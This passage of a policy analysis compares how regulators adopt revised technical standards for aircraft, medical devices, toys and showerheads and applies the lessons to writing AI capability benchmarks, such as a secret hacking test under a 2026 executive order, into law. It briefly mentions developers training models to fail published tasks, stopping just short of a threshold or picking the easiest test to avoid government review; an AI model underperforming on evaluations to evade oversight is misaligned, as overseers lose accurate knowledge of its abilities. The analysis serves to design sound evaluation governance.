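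The FAA timed a later change better. Its acceptance of new standards for light-sport aircraft took effect on July 16, 2026, eight days before the matching new certification rules, according to AVweb's *FAA Accepts New MOSAIC Light-Sport Standards*.

### How ASTM revises a standard and the FAA accepts it

The standards for Part 23 come from Committee F44 of ASTM International, a private standards body. A revision normally starts in a subcommittee, where it needs two-thirds approval, not counting abstentions, and then needs 90% in the main committee. At least 60% of the voting members must return their ballots, and the committee must consider every negative vote submitted with written reasons. ASTM gives each organization one vote and doesn't let producers outnumber the other voters. These rules limit what manufacturers can push through, but they can't ensure that the other voters have the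 time or money to take part.

F44 maintains several dozen standards and one umbrella document, F3264, which lists the edition of each standard that goes with each section of Part 23. The FAA can therefore update the whole set with a single notice. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Normal Category Aeroplanes Certification* (2025), the current edition of F3264, leaves aviation authorities to decide whether to accept a specific revision, with or without limitations.

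The FAA changes some industry standards before accepting them. Its first notice, *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018), announced 63 means of compliance from 30 ASTM standards. The FAA accepted 46 as published and altered the other 17. It also warned applicants that the set didn't cover an electric trim system running out of control. A manufacturer using electric trim had to add another means of compliance, such as the relevant paragraph of the old rule.

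In its second notice, *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2020), the FAA rejected new editions of two standards and kept the 2016 edition on low-speed behavior and the 2015 edition on structural durability. It also rejected tables showing which requirements apply to which airplanes, because they contained errors. In a standard on how an airplane's systems affect its structure, it replaced "remote" with a probability of 10⁻⁵, and "extremely improbable" with 10⁻⁸ for most airplanes and 10⁻⁹ for the highest certification level. The FAA also made one test milder than the committee had, halving the average field strength for one band of radio frequencies from 100 volts per meter to 50.

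A regulator can thus adopt a committee's method but set its own numbers without persuading the committee. In 2020 the FAA replaced F44's clause on the mounts of engines behind and above the cabin with one that requires the mounts to withstand 18 times the force of gravity. It made much the same replacement in 2025 and 2026, although the committee had issued newer editions of the standard by then.

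The FAA can also change its conditions for accepting a text that hasn't been revised. In *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025), it accepted the 2020 edition of a guide to electrical loads unchanged. Eighteen months later, in *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), it accepted the same edition only with several changes. Applicants now have to read "should" as "must" throughout and add data on lithium-ion batteries.

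After accepting editions of the umbrella document in 2018 and 2020, the FAA accepted further editions in *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2022), in *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2024), and in notices in 2025 and 2026. The notices came 12 to 28 months apart. The latest acceptance took effect on November 18, 2026, a year after ASTM last updated that edition.

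That is quick for federal regulation, but it could be too slow for an AI benchmark. A regulator that needed a year to accept a test could have adopted SWE-bench Pro after OpenAI had retracted its recommendation.

The FAA moves faster by not making the standards binding. It described its 2025 notice as guidance without legal force of its own, and the acceptance took effect on the day of publication. In 2018 the FAA asked for public comments only after it had accepted the standards. It promised to consider the comments at the next review and said it might forward them to the ASTM committee. The public therefore had its main say in 2016, over the objectives, and has had less say over the methods since.

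### What counts as a correction

The FAA's acceptance of an ASTM standard carries over without a new notice if ASTM reapproves the standard unchanged or makes an editorial correction that doesn't alter its meaning. If ASTM revises the technical content, the FAA has to accept the standard again.

This distinction would be useful for AI benchmarks, but it is harder to draw. In the hypothetical hacking test, deleting broken tasks pushed a model over the threshold for review, even though the deletion looks like a correction. A maintainer could instead classify changes by their effect. If rescoring the stored answers of earlier models leaves every result on the same side of the threshold, the regulator's acceptance could carry over to the new version. Otherwise the regulator would have to examine it.

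### How long old methods last, and who else may propose one

The FAA doesn't set an end date for the old ASTM editions. In an advisory circular on the process, issued before the new rule took effect, the FAA (2017) promised to keep accepting earlier means of compliance "if appropriate, for the airplane and technology". Applicants who want to use an edition the FAA has never accepted can ask for a decision that applies only to their project.

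Applicants can also propose their own methods, but they must identify where they depart from an accepted method and explain why the alternative meets the rule's intent. FAA staff then weigh the proposal's technical quality, the applicant's ability, the safety risk and any controversial aspects. The FAA doesn't show the method to third parties without the applicant's permission, which protects the applicant's investment but prevents rivals and the public from checking whether the FAA has let someone use an easier test. A similar arrangement for AI would let a developer propose a better harness for its own model, but would carry the same risk of an easier test going unnoticed.

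Two companies objected during the rulemaking that the FAA was handing its job to a private body. Abbott Aerospace argued that the ASTM standards would be "de facto law" because they offered the only realistic path to approval. Kestrel Aircraft opposed giving public guidance to an organization that would sell it back to industry. The FAA answered that nobody has to use ASTM's standards, that the old Part 23 remains available for free, and that interested companies can easily afford the documents. The 15-page umbrella document costs $80, and applicants also need the standards it lists.

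The FAA's answer is legally sound, but the objectors raised a valid practical concern. In its own circular, the FAA describes accepted consensus standards as "the most expeditious path" and warns that alternatives can take extra time. A small company with limited money will usually take the fast path, regardless of its legal status.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, pointed to a case in which it believed consensus standards had not protected adequately against flutter, a vibration that can tear an airplane apart. The FAA replied that its own specialists would judge whether the standards were good enough. The many changes in its notices suggest that the specialists read the standards critically, but don't show whether they caught everything that mattered.

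When the FAA assesses an ASTM standard, it checks whether the standard provides at least the level of safety of the old Part 23, which decades of flying had tested. AI regulators have no earlier rule that provides such a baseline for a model's hacking ability. The FAA also accepts the standard only for traditional airplanes, and novel designs need a separate evaluation and perhaps a modified method. An AI regulator with the same policy might find that every major release counts as novel.

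### Aircraft equipment: several editions at once

The FAA handles tests for onboard equipment differently. DO-160 is a set of laboratory tests that show whether a radio or flight computer still works after exposure to heat, vibration, salt fog, lightning and other flight conditions. RTCA, a private non-profit, publishes it, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes a technically identical text.

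RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 135 Environmental Testing* (2025) describes the revision process. The committee has a chair from the manufacturer Textron and a representative from the FAA. Experts responsible for individual chapters collect proposed changes. Committee members prepare a draft with their European colleagues and open it to a final round of review and comment. The full committee then approves the text and submits it to RTCA's Program Management Committee at least 45 days before the meeting that will consider it. EUROCAE's council must also approve any plan for a revision.

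The current edition, DO-160G, dates from December 2010. RTCA accepted public comments on its successor, DO-160H, until January 16, 2026, and planned to work through them in the first half of the year. It expected to publish DO-160H in the fall, about half a year after the March date in an earlier schedule and nearly 16 years after DO-160G. EUROCAE (2025) opened consultation on the European counterpart in November 2025.

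Technology has moved faster than that. RTCA's committee acknowledges that there is no published industry guidance for testing the power inputs of high-voltage electric aircraft, and that manufacturers are writing their own methods, which have nothing in common. Its first step was an internal report for members only, without public review. The committee also questions whether a supplier can claim DO-160 compliance for a general-purpose computing platform on which the buyer installs its own hardware and software. A developer of a general-purpose AI model is in much the same position, because customers choose the tools and instructions used with it.

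A new edition doesn't bind anyone when RTCA publishes it. The FAA recognizes editions in advisory circulars, which describe one acceptable way to comply. It also names particular editions in its technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for specific types of equipment. RTCA issued DO-160F in December 2007, and the FAA took almost two years to recognize it, in *RTCA Document DO-160 versions D, E and F* (2009), but only about six months to recognize DO-160G. The public can comment at this stage too. In 2005, for example, an FAA notice on DO-160E gave people 30 days to comment on a draft circular.

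The FAA's circular for DO-160G, *RTCA Document DO-160 versions D, E, F, and G* (2011), left the older editions in use. The FAA found that all four give an equivalent level of safety, as long as the manufacturer records which one it used. It recommends G for new equipment, but an applicant may ask to use an edition other than the one in the technical standard order. The FAA lists the circular as active, so a manufacturer can still rely on test procedures that RTCA published in 1997.

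The editions differ in how demanding some of their tests are. Between editions E and F, RTCA halved the rate at which water drips on the equipment in one waterproofness test and cut a vibration test from 30 minutes to a minimum of 10. The FAA's circular lists the differences chapter by chapter so applicants can judge whether an old result is good enough.

It makes exceptions where the edition matters most. Critical equipment that must withstand strong radio fields needs edition F or G, while E is acceptable for less critical systems. The fire tests in F are insufficient for large transport airplanes, and even those in G are insufficient for engines.

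Several editions can coexist like this because hazards such as salt fog and lightning have changed little since 1997, and the equipment can't memorize the test. An old AI benchmark may be easier than its replacement, and its items may have leaked into training data. A regulator that accepted four versions at once would let developers choose the one that suited them. The FAA's chapter-by-chapter comparison would still be worth copying because it shows what changed and where an old result is no longer enough.

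### Medical devices: recognition with an end date

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also treats most consensus standards as voluntary, but it usually sets a date for the changeover. Under section 514(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency can recognize all or part of a standard. A company seeking permission to sell a device can then declare that the device conforms, which often reduces the test data it must submit. Anyone may ask the FDA to recognize a standard, and the agency must decide within 60 days and give its reasons in writing. It can withdraw recognition by publishing a notice if the standard is no longer appropriate.

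The FDA's list specifies the edition and any parts the agency doesn't recognize. When a new edition replaces an old one, the entry normally gives a transition period during which the agency accepts declarations under either edition.

Revising IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, can take a long time. The standard is published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national committees with one vote each. Experts from the member countries draft a revision, and the national committees comment and vote on it, usually in two rounds. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favor and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against. The rules balance votes between countries, not between manufacturers and other groups, so a company that wants to influence the result works through its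 national committee.

The IEC published the second amendment to the standard's third edition in August 2020. In 2021, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation issued an American version with some national differences, which the FDA recognizes. The FDA accepted declarations under the previous version in new applications until December 2023, about 40 months after the IEC published the amendment.

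Device makers need much of that time because they may have to redesign a power supply, order parts and book a laboratory. An AI developer can rerun an automated benchmark in days, so a transition period of a few weeks or months might be enough. A long overlap would also let developers choose the version that suits them. The model that crossed the threshold only after the maintainer deleted the broken tasks would avoid government review for as long as the regulator accepted results from the old version.

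If the FDA does nothing about a new edition of a standard, it continues to recognize the old one. Companies can still use the new edition, but until the FDA recognizes it, they can't rely on a simple declaration and may have to submit the underlying test data.

### Toys: a revision that takes effect by default

Congress chose a much faster procedure for toys. In 2008 it made ASTM F963, until then a voluntary toy safety standard, a mandatory federal one. Section 2056b of Title 15 of the U.S. Code sets out how later editions become law. ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission of a revision, and the new text becomes binding 180 days later unless the commission tells ASTM, within 90 days of the notice, that the revision does not improve the safety of toys. If the commission does so, the existing edition remains in force.

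The revision goes through the same ASTM ballots as an airplane standard, but in a different committee. After that, the government has to act only if it objects.

The 2023 edition changed requirements for noise, access to batteries, projectiles and materials that expand when wet. ASTM notified the commission in October 2023. The commission didn't object, and in January 2024 it published a rule to update the citation in its regulations. The new edition replaced one from 2017 and became mandatory on April 20, 2024. The process took six months from ASTM's notice, compared with a year for the FAA's latest acceptance, and the result was binding. Toys made after the changeover had to meet the new edition, so there was no long period in which toy makers could use either one.

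The procedure protects against a slow regulator, but it gives the committee a lot of power. If toy makers won a vote to weaken a requirement, the commission would have to notice, reach a decision and object within 90 days. It can rely on its staff to follow the committee's work and on retailers and consumer groups to warn it. A revision that improves safety in one respect and weakens it in another would be hard to judge, because the commission's ground for objecting is that a revision does not improve safety.

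Ninety days would be little time to review a revised AI benchmark. A toy safety expert can compare two editions of a standard clause by clause, but errors in a benchmark may become apparent only when someone works through the tasks, as OpenAI's reviewers did with SWE-bench Verified. An agency with a small technical staff could easily let a faulty revision become law. Automatic adoption would be safer for changes that the agency can check by running a program, such as a repaired grader or a larger memory limit.

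### Showerheads: a duty to follow, without a deadline

Under energy and water rules for household products, the government must follow the standards committee's revisions, but it also has to complete a full rulemaking. The U.S. Code's *Test procedures* (42 U.S.C. 6293) takes its tests for showerheads and faucets from a 1989 standard by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). If ASME revises the tests and the American National Standards Institute approves the revision, the secretary of energy "shall amend" the federal procedure to match. Congress imposed the same duty for toilets and urinals.

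The secretary can refuse only by issuing a rule, and only if the revised test would not produce results that reflect "a representative average use cycle or period of use" or would be unduly burdensome to conduct. The first condition is essentially a requirement of validity. It would be harder to apply to AI than to showerheads, which most people use in much the same way, because two customers may use the same model in entirely different ways.

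Anyone can petition for a change to a test procedure. Once the Secretary of Energy decides that an amendment is due, the department must publish a proposal and take comments for at least 60 days, or up to 270 for good cause. Manufacturers then have 180 days before any claim they make about a product's water use must be based on the new test. A company that faces undue hardship can ask for up to 180 more days. The comment period and the changeover together take at least 240 days, not counting the time the department needs to write the rule.

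The paragraph on showerheads sets no deadline for the secretary to follow a revision, although the secretary also has a general duty to review test procedures every seven years. An old test can therefore stay in use for a long time. The department used a 1996 edition of the ASME standard until October 2013, when it moved to the 2012 edition, and ASME had published others in between. The duty to follow the committee sped up adoption less than the toy law's default did.

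Congress set tests differently for different products in the statute. For ceiling fans and transformers, it named a starting test and said that the secretary "may review and revise" it. For traffic signals, it tied the test to the method in effect on August 8, 2005. Legislators who want a benchmark to stay current therefore have to decide how much discretion to give the regulator and set a deadline for using that discretion.

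### Comparing the procedures

Industry capture, in which companies shape a rule to suit themselves, is a risk in all of these procedures because manufacturers supply much of the expertise. Voting rules reduce that risk inside the committees. Outside them, the risk depends largely on whether a weak revision needs the regulator's approval or takes effect unless the regulator objects. But requiring approval lets companies benefit from delay if the old test is easier for them. The table's ratings of capture risk are judgments about how each procedure is set up, not measurements of how often capture has happened.

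| Procedure | Speed | Public control | Risk of industry capture | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 23 and ASTM standards | About a year for the latest edition | Strong over the objectives; weaker over methods, though the FAA can rewrite any clause | Moderate: industry helps draft the methods, and applicants' own methods can stay private | Accepted editions remain usable; applicants can ask to use a new one case by case |
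| DO-160 equipment tests | Nearly 16 years between the last two editions, on RTCA's schedule; six months to two years for FAA recognition | Public comment on RTCA's draft, and sometimes on the FAA's circular | Moderate: manufacturers help run the committee, and applicants can often choose an older edition | Old editions remain usable |
| FDA recognition of IEC 60601-1 | About 40 months until the old version ended | Anyone can request recognition; the FDA can leave out parts | Moderate: companies can work through national committees, but the FDA decides what to recognize | The old edition stays recognized; the new one may require more data |
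| Toy standard | 180 days from ASTM's notice | The commission can object within 90 days, on safety grounds | High if the commission lacks staff to check revisions | The new edition becomes binding |
| Showerhead and faucet tests | At least 240 days for comments and changeover; years in practice | Public comment on every amendment; narrow grounds for refusal | Moderate: the department has to justify a refusal, but delay preserves the old test | The old test stays binding |

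## Choosing the legal form and the maintainer of an AI benchmark

A legislator giving an AI benchmark legal force has to decide how much of it to put in the statute and who may change the rest. Most of the options have a counterpart in the rules for airplanes, medical devices or toys, but these options can fail in different ways when the test is an AI benchmark.

### Five ways to put a benchmark into law

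**Naming the benchmark in the statute** is the simplest option. Legislators vote on the test in public, and no agency can quietly swap it for an easier one. But only the legislature can replace it. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted a few months, and Congress rarely amends a statute that fast. The name alone also doesn't specify which version applies. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the US Supreme Court said that a statute citing another specific law normally means that law as it stood when the citing statute was enacted. If a court read a benchmark's name the same way, developers would have to use the version that existed at enactment, even after its maintainer had withdrawn it.

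**Citing a dated edition** removes that doubt because every developer can find out exactly which test applies. But it also preserves the edition's mistakes. In the hypothetical intrusion test, the ten broken tasks would stay in the legal test until someone amended the rule. An old edition can also become impossible to run. A laboratory can still carry out a vibration test from 1997, but if a benchmark's grader is a commercial AI model and the supplier retires it, nobody can produce a valid score. The edition should therefore rely only on software that the maintainer can store.

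**A law can adopt revisions automatically, subject to a veto.** Congress does this for the toy standard so that it stays current when the regulator is slow. With a benchmark, a revision can change who has to comply even if the threshold score stays the same. Models' scores rose significantly when Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath. If a law had imposed a duty on models above a fixed score on that test and adopted the correction automatically, more models could have become subject to the duty without any change in the models or the law's text.

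**Stating the purpose in law and letting an agency list accepted tests** is close to what the FAA and FDA do. The agency can add a harder test or drop a leaked one without changing the legal duty. Letting developers choose among the accepted tests, as aviation applicants do, would work badly when the test triggers a review. A developer who wanted to avoid the review would pick the listed hacking test on which its model did worst. The agency should choose the test in that case, or require several. It also needs enough staff to keep the list current, because a neglected one goes out of date just as a statute does.

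Executive Order 14409 **leaves the method wholly to an agency**. The order doesn't specify how its classified benchmark will work, as Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes. An agency with this much freedom can repair a test in days and keep the tasks secret. It can also let the work lapse or adjust the test to suit a favored company, and outsiders would have no written method to hold it to. If the mandate comes from the executive branch, the next administration can cancel it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) finds this weakness in most federal rules on evaluating AI.

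For most purposes, the list of accepted tests is the best of the five options, provided the statute requires the agency to keep the list up to date.

### Two sample clauses

The hypothetical regulator's rule might read like this:

> A developer must obtain a government review before releasing any AI model that scores 60% or more on the Intrusion Benchmark.

The clause doesn't specify an edition, harness, grader or scoring rule. So the developer whose model scored 48 or 71, depending on the harness, could skip the review and have a reasonable defense in court.

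A more maintainable version is longer:

> Before release, the Agency must review any AI model that can break into ordinary business networks with little human help. It must publish a list of tests for this ability, giving each test's edition, tools and limits, method of grading and scoring, and the score at which review begins, but it may keep the tasks secret. The Agency chooses which listed tests a model takes, and must give comparable models the same tests. It must re-examine each test at least once a year and publish its reasons for keeping, changing or removing it. It must invite public comment before it changes a test, unless the change leaves every earlier model on the same side of the review threshold. If no listed test is adequate for a model, the Agency may rely on other evidence and must give the developer its reasons in writing. A developer may have the assessment repeated by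 a body that did not write the test.

Under this version, the agency must decide in advance whether the 50-command limit applies to each copy of the model or to the whole team. When the limit no longer matches how people use models, the agency can change the list without an amendment to the statute. A court can also use the stated purpose to help judge whether the change was reasonable.

The permission to rely on other evidence is the riskiest part, because an agency could abuse it by declaring every test inadequate. Without it, though, the duty would disappear whenever a test failed. The requirement of written reasons and the right to a second assessment reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. Moving the number out of the statute would also lead lawyers to argue about what counts as an "ordinary" network or "little" help.

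### What US and EU law allow

A federal agency needs approval from the Office of the Federal Register to incorporate an outside document into a regulation. Under the office's rules (1 CFR part 51), the approval covers one edition and excludes future revisions, so an agency can't write "the latest version of the Intrusion Benchmark" into a regulation. The people affected must also have reasonable access to the document. Secret tasks can't meet that condition, so the agency would have to incorporate a written test method that leaves them out.

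These rules bind agencies but not Congress, so Congress could provide for automatic updates to the toy standard. The FDA's list of recognized standards avoids the problem because device makers don't have to use those standards. If a developer had no alternative to the listed tests, a court might well treat the list as a binding rule and ask whether the agency had followed the procedure for making one.

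Under the Administrative Procedure Act's notice-and-comment procedure, an agency publishes a proposal, considers public comments, explains its final rule and normally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The agency can skip the comments for good cause, for example if a correction is too minor to need them, and the act exempts military functions. Courts also expect an agency to disclose the technical data behind a proposal, which would be awkward if the data were scores on a classified test. A voluntary program can usually avoid this procedure because it imposes no duty, which probably helps explain how the White House completed its framework in two months.

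The US Constitution limits the power a legislature can give to a private maintainer. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large groups of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company helps calculate the charges, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. A consortium may therefore write the next version of a benchmark, but an agency should have a real opportunity to reject it. A law that treats the agency's silence as consent is more open to challenge than one that requires its approval.

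Courts have also widened public access to private standards that have legal force. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that posts legal texts online, against ASTM and two other standards bodies. It held that posting standards noncommercially was fair use when agencies had incorporated them into law, but it did not hold that the standards lose their copyright. In 2024 the European Union's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to four technical standards on toys and on nickel in consumer goods, because such standards form part of EU law.

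Benchmark tasks lose much of their value once developers can train on them. Publishing a toy standard, by contrast, does little harm, because a manufacturer who has read the test for small parts still has to make a toy that passes it. If an agency incorporated a whole benchmark into a US regulation, copyright might not stop someone from posting the tasks online. This is another reason to keep the tasks separate from the test method, which the public should be able to read.

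### Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act

The European Union put a number in the law and gave the European Commission the power to change it. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds in Article 51 and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators". A delegated act is a binding measure adopted under a power granted in legislation. Article 97 requires the Commission to consult experts from the member states first. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect.

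This resembles the toy law's veto, except that a public body drafts the change and the legislature's two branches can stop it. Without a new law, the Commission could use the power to raise the compute figure from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, or to specify a benchmark with its edition and test conditions.

The article is weaker on when the Commission has to act. It must do so "when necessary" for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art", but it has no deadline for checking whether they do. The article's two examples of relevant developments can also justify opposite changes. Better algorithms produce the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets many more developers reach 10^25, which might be a reason to raise it if the class is meant for the most advanced models. A yearly duty to publish a decision, even one to change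 nothing, would make it harder for the Commission to avoid the question.

### A secret test under public law

Axios pointed out that Executive Order 14409 classifies the threshold and the benchmarking process, but not the voluntary framework. The framework covers matters such as confidentiality and the protection of developers' intellectual property. The White House still kept the framework private, and an official told Axios in August that the government wasn't going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

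The security reasons for hiding the tasks are strong. A realistic hacking test may contain software flaws that nobody has repaired, or reveal which techniques the NSA knows about. Developers could train a model to fail published tasks. If the threshold were published, a developer could more easily stop just short of it, and foreign governments would learn roughly what level of ability worries the United States. The list of "trusted partners" is also sensitive, because thieves could use it to find out which companies have early access to a powerful model. But these reasons don't justify hiding how often the NSA reviews its test, or how a developer can contest a result.

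Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for records about the framework on August 7 and sued them on September 1. Protect Democracy (2026) argued in its complaint that the records' value was "measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the review. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the group later narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the terms for joining a related clearinghouse, the identities of the trusted partners and the program's legal basis. The narrowed request leaves out the benchmark's tasks and threshold, so the test would still be secret even if the group won.

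On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that this was despite a September agreement with the group. The framework was a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28 records were messages to AI companies about which partners could have early access. The government said the partners' names came from the companies' confidential customer lists.

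To withhold the framework, the government relied on national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and legal privileges for internal and presidential communications. The national security exemption covers only properly classified material, so using it is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the document later. The privilege for internal deliberations mainly protects drafts and advice, so it does not fit well with a framework that the White House has called complete. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

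Critics of the secrecy mostly accept that some of the material should stay hidden. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which 28 groups signed, accepts withholding some portions for security reasons but asks for the release of the framework's standards, requirements and structure. It warns that sharing the framework only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source labs. In a declaration that Protect Democracy filed in the case, the investor Tom Chavez said he had never before had to make decisions in a sector whose federal framework outsiders can't read.

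Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, makes the broader charge that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. That overstates what a voluntary order does, since any regulations would have to come from Congress, as NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) pointed out. The charge more fairly describes what developers may fear after the Anthropic episode in June.

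How secret a threshold can legally be depends on what it is used for. The US tax authority keeps secret its formula for choosing which tax returns to audit. This is acceptable because the formula only determines who is audited, while the public tax code determines what they owe. A secret threshold for a voluntary 30-day examination is similar. If Congress made the examination compulsory, or let the NSA block a release, the secret threshold would determine a developer's legal duties. The Freedom of Information Act generally bars the government from using a rule it should have published, but didn't, against anyone who lacked actual notice of it. Telling each developer the threshold in confidence might satisfy that requirement, but the public still couldn't check that every developer got the same one.

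In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a way to keep the test secret and still have someone check it. Under the order, the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. The proposal would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. The centers already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation acknowledges that the extra step would take time and money.

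Separate assessors would probably catch technical mistakes, such as a broken task or an unrealistic time limit. They would be less useful against political pressure, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors many of these centers. A center that often contradicted the NSA might worry about losing its next contract. It would be safer if it also sent its findings to the congressional intelligence committees.

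### Who should maintain the benchmark

The maintainer writes and repairs the tasks, so it has a lot of influence even if another body makes the legal decision. The candidates for the role differ in what they know and what they stand to gain. The table's ratings are judgments based on how each kind of body works.

| Maintainer | Expertise | Speed | Funding | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
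| Security agency, such as the NSA | Strong on hacking and secret threats | Fast | Defense budget | Has its own uses for the models |
| CAISI, the AI testing center at NIST | Strong on measurement | Moderate | Yearly budget, sensitive to changes in priorities | Also has a mission to promote innovation |
| Standards body | Broad, but companies employ many of the experts | Usually slow | Membership fees, document sales and volunteers' time | Companies help write tests that they will take |
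| Independent consortium | Often strong on AI, uneven on security | Fast | Grants or developers' money | Depends on its funders and may be attached to its own benchmark |

The NSA has the best knowledge of what skilled intruders can do. It also wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A low threshold for classifying models as dangerous would give it access to more of them, and because it breaks into foreign networks, it could use them for more than testing. It therefore has a reason to classify too many models as dangerous, while a developer has the opposite incentive.

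CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has fewer reasons to favor either result, but its position is insecure. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute and moved its focus toward competitiveness and national security. Layoffs at NIST had already threatened its staffing. Ho and colleagues found no public sign that CAISI was continuing a pilot program that had tested seven AI applications with 51 adversarial testers and 19 ordinary users. Two of the eight people who wrote the pilot's report had left NIST by the time it came out. A benchmark that needs the same maintenance every year would suffer from this kind of turnover.

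A statutory duty to maintain a benchmark would protect that work only if Congress also funded it. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires federal agencies to plan evaluations of their programs, but Congress did not include a recommended provision letting agencies set aside money for those evaluations. Ho and colleagues report that the Treasury has more than 100,000 employees but fewer than five full-time evaluation staff.

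Standards bodies have rules to balance the interests of companies, users and regulators, which slows them down. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) describes how companies began to form small private consortia around the 1980s, which worked faster because fewer interests took part. An AI consortium could also gain speed this way, so its independence depends on who sits on it and who funds it. Disclosure helps outsiders judge that independence. A California bill, SB 813, requires independent verification organizations to submit the standards and methods they use to evaluate models, according to a declaration by State Senator Josh Becker that Protect Democracy also filed.

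Several bodies can share the work of maintaining a benchmark. For a hacking benchmark, CAISI could own the public test method, the NSA could supply and guard the tasks, and a research center could run the test. For software that hospitals buy, a standards body would be a better choice, because the tasks need less secrecy and the views of doctors and patients matter more. Either way, the law should make one official responsible for the whole test. Otherwise, the bodies could each wait for another to repair it.

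### The case against writing benchmarks into law

Some researchers would rather keep benchmarks out of binding rules or give them a smaller role. One of their objections is that a benchmark rarely measures the outcome a law is meant to achieve. Ho and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy on diagnostic questions doesn't show whether using it in a hospital reduces misdiagnoses. Measuring that requires a control group. When Colorado's labor department took part in a randomized trial of an AI tool for handling benefit claims, the staff liked the tool but it didn't save them time. Ho and colleagues want agencies to use pilots, randomized trials and continuous quality checks instead, and argue that US law already gives agencies the authority to do this.

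Their account of that law also shows that an agency that sets its own target can loosen it after missing it. The Social Security Administration aimed to process initial disability claims in 164 days in 2023. It took 218 days, then set its 2025 goal at 215.

The argument is strong for AI that a government buys and uses, which is the main concern of Ho and colleagues. It is weaker for dangerous abilities. Officials can't use a randomized trial to decide whether to examine a hacking model before its release, because the trial would require releasing it.

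Abdu and Jacobs object to the way benchmarks acquire authority. A technical standard gets its legitimacy from a long process in which experts and affected groups agree on a text, and an evaluation then checks whether a product meets it. In AI, they argue, the evaluation comes first and replaces the agreement. AI companies design many of the evaluations and choose among them strategically. Once a company's test looks like a standard, the company looks like an expert on child safety or elections. Abdu and Jacobs don't think more formal procedures alone would solve this, because those procedures would give more authority to choices that are still political. They want the public decision about goals to come before the test.

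This is a good argument against naming an existing company benchmark in a statute. It is weaker against a law that states its purpose first and lets a public body choose the tests, although somebody still has to make sure that people other than developers have a say in that choice.

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that any measure loses its value once people aim for it. They want the law to specify procedures, such as who takes part in a decision and what counts as evidence of harm, and they would give every major evaluation framework an expiry date. They overstate how fast a measure loses its value. They say AI models learn from an evaluation while taking it, but a model's weights normally stay fixed during a test. The adaptation happens when the developer trains the next version, so a maintainer has some time to replace the tasks.

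Gasser and colleagues also want regulators to use several measures instead of a single score. This protects against the failure of any one test, but the law still has to specify how to combine the results. Suppose three tests each wrongly flag a harmless model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. If a review is required whenever any test flags a model, 27% of harmless models will be wrongly flagged (1 − 0.9³). Requiring all three tests to flag the model reduces this to 0.1% (0.1³), but misses more of the dangerous models. If the law leaves the combination to case-by-case judgment, officials can choose whichever one gives the result they prefer.

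The main reply to all three works is that enforcement needs some fixed test. Two developers with equally capable models should get the same treatment, and a court can't easily review a $1 million daily fine if the violation depends on an open-ended discussion of risk. When the government made Anthropic suspend its model without such a test, the company had no result to dispute. Gasser and colleagues acknowledge that regulators want definite thresholds.

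The test has to be the same for everyone at any given time, but it can change from year to year. It can also have an expiry date, as long as something replaces it when it expires. If the only listed hacking test expired and the law had no fallback, a developer could release its model without a review.

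## Deciding when a benchmark must be reviewed or retired

The longer of the two sample clauses requires the agency to re-examine each test at least once a year. A yearly deadline is easy to enforce, but a benchmark can lose validity between reviews. The agency can also start a review when a measurement, such as the share of models scoring near the top of the scale, reaches a set level, or when an event casts doubt on the test.

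### Reviews by the calendar

The U.S. Code requires the energy secretary to review the test procedures for household appliances at least once every seven years, and either amend each procedure or publish a decision not to. Until 2007 it said only that the secretary "may amend" them. National members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) review its standards about every five years and vote to confirm, revise or withdraw them.

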